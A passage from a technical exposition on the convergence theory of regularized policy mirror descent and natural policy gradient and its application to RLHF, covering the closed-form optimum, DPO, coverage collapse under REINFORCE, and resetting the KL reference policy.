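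For strongly convex regularizers, however, Lan's rate is better. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the smallest step that satisfies Lan's condition is η_MD ≈ 1.1. At that step, each update multiplies Lan's bound by 0.9 and the bound of Zhan and colleagues by 0.99, so a hundredfold reduction takes 44 updates by Lan's analysis and 458 by theirs. The two factors approach each other only as the step grows. Lan's bound is for an average over states, though, while Zhan and colleagues bound the error for every state and action. Applying Lan's bound to a different starting distribution multiplies it by a factor that can be large if the optimal policy rarely visits some states.

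Zhan and colleagues also improve the error floor that comes from inexact Q-values. If every estimate is within δ of the truth and h is strongly convex, the floor for Q becomes

(γδ/(1−γ)) · ( 2 + γδ/(τ(1−γ)) )

which no longer depends on the step size. In the running example this is 18δ + 810δ², where the 2020 bound was 342δ at η = 0.5. Keeping the Q-values within 0.1 of the optimum now requires estimates accurate to about 0.0046 instead of 0.0003. The new floor is lower for every permitted NPG step as long as δ is below 2τ. But it assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. If the maximization itself has an error, that error's contribution to the floor still grows without limit as the step shrinks. This is a real concern for neural networks, which only approximate the maximizing policy.

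### Convergence of the policy itself

Strong convexity makes the optimal policy unique, and both analyses show that the iterates approach it. Without regularization, several policies can be optimal, so the values could in principle converge while the policy keeps moving between them. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, rule this out for a broad class of divergences, including KL, at any constant step size. They show that the value errors have a finite sum, which forces the policies to converge to a single optimal policy.

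With squared Euclidean distance as the divergence, PMD reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps and stays there. With KL, it generally never reaches one exactly, because a multiplicative update cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. Its error still eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the gap between the best and second-best actions.

A KL penalty to the initial policy that shrinks to zero preserves that policy's preferences among equally good actions. In a bandit with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, unregularized NPG converges to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, because each update multiplies the probabilities of the two best actions by the same number and so keeps their ratio fixed. The vanishing KL penalty leads to the same limit, whereas a vanishing entropy bonus leads to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

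Some related methods have weaker guarantees for the policy. Jia and Lan obtain a linear rate for the values in value mirror descent by restarting the algorithm each time the bound halves. For a single run with a constant step, they show only that the divergence between the optimal policy and the output stays below a multiple of 1/(1−γ), which does not guarantee that it goes to zero.

Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces*, study a KL penalty to a fixed reference when the set of actions may be infinite and the algorithm learns its Q-values as it goes. The KL divergence can then be infinite even if the reference covers every action. They address this by refining the Q-estimates more times per policy update as training proceeds. The divergence stays bounded if the number of refinements per update grows logarithmically.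 Linear convergence requires the number to grow in proportion to the updates already made, and the proof needs a further assumption about which states the policies visit. They also assume that a linear function of known features can represent the Q-values exactly.

### RLHF as an entropy-regularized bandit

Zhan and colleagues list KL(p‖π_ref) as an example regularizer, so their theorem covers the RLHF penalty directly. The algorithm doesn't change, because KL(p‖π_ref) differs from negative entropy by a term linear in p. Linear terms cancel in the Bregman divergence, so D_h is still the KL divergence.

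*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the KL-regularized theory as "a straightforward extension" of the entropy-regularized one. For a single prompt, with the whole response as one action, it follows from the split of the KL term given earlier:

E_p[r] − β KL(p‖π_ref) = E_p[r + β log π_ref] + β H(p)

The right-hand side is an entropy-regularized bandit with τ = β and reward r + β log π_ref. This reward can lie far outside [0, 1], but the bandit proof doesn't rely on that range. Token-by-token penalties give the same objective when γ = 1, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

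Cen and colleagues' bandit optimum is softmax(reward/τ). Putting in the new reward gives

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the standard closed form for the RLHF optimum, which Chi and colleagues also give. It sets an exchange rate between reward and prior probability: a response that the reference model considers ten times less likely needs β log 10, or about 2.3β, more reward to become equally likely. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes only Z(x), so the optimum is unaffected by the constant that human comparisons leave undetermined.

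Solving the closed form for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖π⋆)

Maximizing the RLHF objective is thus the same as minimizing a KL divergence to a known target, and the objective is concave in the probabilities. Because the Q-values are fixed rewards, analyzing RLHF in this form requires only the elementary bandit result, not Theorem 1.

The reduction also replaces the log|A| term in the bound on the reward lost to regularization. Let y⋆ be the response with the highest reward. Comparing π⋆ with the policy that always outputs y⋆ shows that the penalty lowers the expected reward by at most β log(1/π_ref(y⋆|x)). This bound depends on how likely the reference model is to produce y⋆, not on the total number of responses.

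### The path from the reference policy

RLHF normally starts at π_ref, and from there one can follow NPG exactly. The formula below is a derivation from Cen and colleagues' bandit update rather than one of their theorems. With the new reward, the update is

log π_{t+1} = (1−ηβ) log π_t + η r + ηβ log π_ref + (a constant)

Suppose π_t is proportional to π_ref exp(c_t r), which is true at the start with c₀ = 0. Then π_{t+1} has the same form, with c_{t+1} = (1−ηβ)c_t + η. Hence, for 0 < η ≤ 1/β,

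π_t ∝ π_ref exp(c_t r),  c_t = (1 − (1−ηβ)^t)/β

c_t rises from 0 to 1/β, and does so in one step when η = 1/β. Each intermediate policy is the exact optimum for a larger penalty coefficient, 1/c_t, so stopping early has the same effect as using a larger β. This also holds without a penalty, where c_t = ηt, so t steps of pure reward maximization give the optimum for β = 1/(ηt).

Consider three responses with π_ref = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and rewards (0, 0.5, 1), and let β = 0.5 and η = 1.

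| Updates | c_t | Equivalent β | Policy | Mean reward | KL to π_ref | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.35, 0.46, 0.19) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | (0.28, 0.47, 0.25) | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.414 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.5 | (0.21, 0.47, 0.32) | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.422 |

Two updates achieve 93% of the possible gain in J but only 74% of the eventual gain in reward. The best response never becomes the most likely one, because its reward is only 0.5 higher than the middle response's. The reference model made it four times less likely than the middle response, and at β = 0.5 its reward would have to be 0.69 higher to make up for that.

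*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves the corresponding equivalence for an RLHF objective that combines several rewards with safety constraints. An NPG step of size 1/(β + 1/η_MD) equals a mirror descent step with two KL penalties, one to π_ref with weight β and one to the current policy with weight 1/η_MD. This is the conversion from the start of the section with γ = 0 and τ = β.

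The policy follows this path exactly only if the rewards are exact. If the reward model is off by at most δ on every response, the log-probabilities can be off by up to 2c_tδ after t updates and up to 2δ/β in the limit. In the example, with δ = 0.1, a response's probability could be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after the first update and about 1.5 in the limit. Errors in the reward model therefore affect the result more when β is smaller or training is longer.

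The reference policy must also give every response a positive probability, because multiplying zero by exp(c_t r) leaves it at zero. The policy needs a separate parameter for each prompt-response pair, so that raising one response's parameter affects the other responses' probabilities only through normalization. The single step at η = 1/β takes little computation with three responses, but even a short text task has 10^112 possible responses, too many to list when computing the sum Z(x).

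## What the theory does and does not explain about RLHF

The part of the theory that people use most in RLHF is the closed form for the optimum, which is older than the convergence theorem. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and co-authors turned it into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three lines:

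r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) = β log( π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x) )

loss(π) = −Σ log σ( r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) )

The first line solves the closed form for the reward. The second subtracts the reward of the rejected response y₋ from that of the preferred response y₊, which cancels the incomputable sum Z(x). The third puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, where σ is the logistic function, and gives a loss that ordinary supervised training can minimize. At β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% for y₊ requires the odds of y₊ over y₋ to be e^10, or about 22,000, times what they were under the reference model.

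DPO does not account for uncertainty in the fitted preferences, however few comparisons lie behind them. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which Chi co-wrote, adds a term for this uncertainty. VPO favours reward functions whose best policy would score highly when it can collect new comparisons (online), and disfavours them when it has only a fixed dataset (offline). Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward, so VPO sets the reward's average under a chosen calibration policy to zero. The closed form then turns the extra term into β times the average of log π under the calibration policy. In effect, VPO is DPO plus a KL term that pushes the model away from the calibration policy online and towards it offline. With linear function approximation, its regret after T online rounds grows as √T, and its offline error with N comparisons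 shrinks as 1/√N if the data cover enough responses, both up to logarithmic factors.

Neither derivation needs a convergence rate. Chi and colleagues cover both methods in their tutorial and acknowledge at the end that PPO often outperforms methods with better guarantees. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes a section on RLHF but refers readers to the tutorial for policy optimization.

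### A known optimum that is hard to sample

With exact rewards, the optimal RLHF policy π⋆ has an explicit formula, and one can sample from it without training anything. Rejection sampling draws responses from π_ref, keeping each with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward for that prompt, until one is kept. The kept response follows π⋆ exactly. Because a response with reward r_max is always kept, the expected number of draws is at most one divided by the probability that π_ref gives such a response.

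The average of that bound over prompts is the quantity that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call response coverage:

C_π = E_x[ 1/π(optimal responses | x) ]

Lower coverage is better. If a model gives the best response one time in six, its coverage is 6, and 26 draws include the best response more than 99% of the time. Training is worthwhile because doing it once removes the need for repeated draws for every answer. But the network has to represent the reweighted distribution, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover whether it can.

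### Shared parameters

In the 2020 proof, every action has its own parameter, but in a neural network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Linear Function Approximation* (Cayci, He and Srikant, 2021) studies a simple version of this, in which the policy is the softmax of θᵀφ(s,a) for fixed features φ.

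The first analysis covers a variant of entropy-regularized NPG that averages its updates and caps their size at R. Its error falls as (log T)/T, down to a floor set by how badly the features fit the soft Q-function. The main condition is that training keeps visiting the states that the optimal policy visits. But the floor contains a factor of about 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability that the policy ever gives an action, and the proof guarantees only p_min ≥ exp(−2R/τ)/|A|. With 10^112 possible responses, the bound is useless unless the features fit almost perfectly.

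For ordinary NPG, Cayci and colleagues prove linear convergence with the same factor 1−ητ, again down to an error floor, but under stronger conditions: the policy must keep sampling the optimal policy's actions throughout training, the Fisher matrix must be invertible at the start, and the step size must be small. The analysis also assumes that training starts from a uniform policy, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model.

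Sharing costs nothing if the reward is itself linear in the features, r = φᵀθ⋆. The gradient formula of Huang and colleagues then makes the slope of the RLHF objective equal to

F · ( θ⋆ − β(θ − θ_ref) )

where F is the Fisher matrix. NPG cancels F, so each step moves θ a fraction ηβ of the way to its optimum, θ_ref + θ⋆/β. This is the bandit result again, with one parameter per feature instead of one per response. Real reward models have no reason to be linear in the policy's features, and the features of a real network change during training.

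### Errors in the reward

Converging quickly to the optimum doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to a bad response that π_ref produces once in a thousand tries, and 0 to everything else. At β = 0.1, the exact optimal policy produces the bad response 96% of the time. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because the penalty per response grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under π_ref.

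The χ² divergence, E_q[(p/q − 1)²], grows much faster with that ratio. In the same example, adding β/2 times the χ² divergence from π_ref to the penalty holds the bad response at 0.9%. Audrey Huang and co-authors proposed such a mixed penalty for preference optimization in 2024. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits their method with provable guarantees against over-optimization, where a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case probability ratio is of order exp(1/β) with KL alone and 1 + 1/β with the mixed penalty. But the mixed penalty also holds back a rare response that is good.

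### Coverage collapse

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses descendants of REINFORCE, which estimates the plain policy gradient from samples. These include PPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can fail to make good use of a capable base model, even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response.

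Their counterexample has a single prompt and a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64. The best response has reward 1 and initial probability 1/6. The second-best response has reward 1 − 3ε and initial probability 1/3, and about 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability. The base model's coverage is 6.

At first both good responses beat the average reward by nearly the same amount, but plain gradient steps scale with a response's probability, so the runner-up's parameter rises twice as fast. This widens the runner-up's lead, which makes its parameter rise even faster. Soon the best response's probability is falling even though its parameter is still rising. The average reward keeps rising because the runner-up is nearly as good, so the reward curve doesn't show this decline. By the time the worthless responses have nearly disappeared, the best response is so rare that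 its gradient has almost vanished.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They prove that getting within ε of the best reward and staying there takes at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 a √ε)

steps at any learning rate a up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty to the base model. At a = 1/5 the bound is less than one step for ε = 0.01, about 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and about 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. In the last case, the two best responses differ in reward by only 0.0003, which is probably finer than a learned reward model can resolve.

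A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best reward. The proof requires β ≤ 3ε/log 4, or about 0.002 at ε = 0.001. With β that small, a hundredfold fall in a response's probability adds only 0.01 to its effective reward. A stronger penalty would protect coverage, but the optimal policy under that penalty would not get within ε of the best reward.

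That requirement also limits what the theorem implies for RLHF. Since ε is at most 1/64, the theorem doesn't apply to any β above 0.034 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Someone who wants the regularized optimum for its own sake may be content with a larger β. The collapse also requires graded rewards. If every response is either right or wrong, the average reward for a prompt is the probability of a right answer. With a tabular policy, exact gradients and small steps, that probability can't fall below its starting value.

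### Fixed and moving references compared

Huang and colleagues also ran a milder version of the problem, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 for the two good responses, starting probabilities of 1/16 and 1/3, and 100 worthless responses. The table gives the number of updates until the average reward reaches 0.99. The NPG figure comes from the formula for c_t in the previous section, not from their experiment.

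| Update | Reference for the KL penalty | Penalty strength | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | base model | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| NPG, step size 1 | base model | 0.042 | 87 |
| Plain gradient | latest policy, reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Plain gradient | latest policy, reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

The first two rows have the same objective, so the fixed reference alone is not enough to cause the delay. NPG steps don't shrink as a response's probability falls, and the best response becomes more likely at every step. The 2020 theory therefore explains why exact natural gradients would work well on the RLHF objective, but not why the cruder gradients that laboratories use succeed.

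### Why resetting the reference helps

The last two rows show the remedy Huang and colleagues propose. Each round maximizes the reward minus a strong penalty, (1/η) KL(π‖π_t), for moving away from the latest policy π_t, and the resulting policy becomes the next reference. The strong penalty keeps each round's target close to π_t, where the gradient is still informative, and updating the reference each round lets small improvements add up.

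If every round is exact, the method is mirror descent without a fixed penalty, and its reward error satisfies

J⋆ − J(π_t) ≤ log(C_base)/(ηt)

The proof is short. Let p_t be the probability of an optimal response to some prompt after t rounds. The closed form gives

log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = η · (reward gap after the round) + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)

Each gap is therefore at most 1/η times the increase in log p. These increases add up to at most log(1/p_0), and the gap never grows, so the gap after t rounds is at most log(1/p_0)/(ηt). Averaging over prompts gives the bound. With coverage 6 and η = 1, 180 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. If the policy instead starts uniform over the 10^112 responses and only one is optimal, the log term rises from log 6 ≈ 1.8 to about 260, and the same guarantee requires about 26,000 rounds.

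Approximate rounds give nearly the same rate, log(2C_base)/(ηT) after T rounds, if each new policy is within a KL divergence of

1 / ( 64 C_base T² log(eT) )

of its exact target. For most prompts, every intermediate policy then produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. The tolerance is severe. For coverage 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and "most" means about 80% of prompts. By contrast, Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

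Resets also weaken the original safeguard. They make a distant policy easier to reach without making the reward model any more reliable there. By the equivalence in the previous section, the 180 exact rounds in the example end at the same policy as a fixed penalty with β of roughly 0.006, which is far too weak to contain the mis-scored response described earlier.

### PPO, GRPO and Kimi-style training

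Huang and colleagues use this to derive guarantees for simplified versions of real algorithms when policies and rewards are linear in the same features. PPO with resets and a KL penalty but no clipping needs on the order of C_base B³/ε³ gradient steps, where B bounds the size of the rewards. The number of samples it needs is on the order of that figure multiplied by the number of features. The simplification is substantial because this version uses raw rewards instead of the advantage estimates in standard PPO and GRPO.

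Clipping has a different role in their analysis, which is to limit how much a few responses with large probability ratios can distort an estimate. This reduces the data needed for policies that aren't linear. The KL penalty still keeps each round easy, and whether clipping could preserve coverage without the KL penalty is an open question.

Moonshot used mirror descent more directly for its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Its method fits log(π/π_t) to η times the reward by least squares, after subtracting a baseline. The exact baseline is the logarithm of a sum over all responses, which is hard to estimate from a few samples, so K2 subtracts the average reward instead. Xu and colleagues show that using the average adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, with a weight that adapts to the current rewards, so the method solves a different problem from the intended one.

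The shortcut can differ greatly from the exact update. Suppose that 10% of responses are correct and the KL penalty to the latest policy has strength 0.05. The exact update would multiply the probability of each wrong response by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while Xu and colleagues' formula for the shortcut gives a factor of about 0.11, which raises the success rate to 90%. Since estimates from a handful of responses are unreliable, the smaller step is arguably better. On mathematical reasoning tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the shortcut was more stable than the version with an estimated log-sum and performed better than GRPO.

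Huang and colleagues treat the same shortcut as a bias. They control it with a stronger penalty, and their bound on the number of gradient steps rises to C_base^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2). Estimating the log-sum instead reduces the number of gradient steps by a factor of 1/√ε but increases the number of samples by the same factor. The two analyses are compatible because a bias towards the latest policy slows exact optimization but also limits the damage from noisy estimates.

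### Who still uses the penalty

Published training recipes disagree about the KL penalty, as the survey by Huang and colleagues makes clear.

| Treatment of the KL reference | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the starting model | InstructGPT (2022), Tülu 3 (2024) |
| Reset or updated during training | DeepSeekMath (2024), DeepSeek-R1, ProRL, Kimi K1.5 and K2 (2025), KARL (2026) |
| No KL penalty | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, OLMo 3 (2025) |

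The fixed penalty of the original RLHF objective is thus one of several options. DeepSeekMath resets its reference when it retrains the reward model, and the retraining also addresses the weakened safeguard. ProRL resets its reference because the penalty to a fixed one could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which drop the penalty, train reasoning, where a program can often check the answer. There is then no learned reward model to exploit, which removes one of the main reasons for staying near the starting model.
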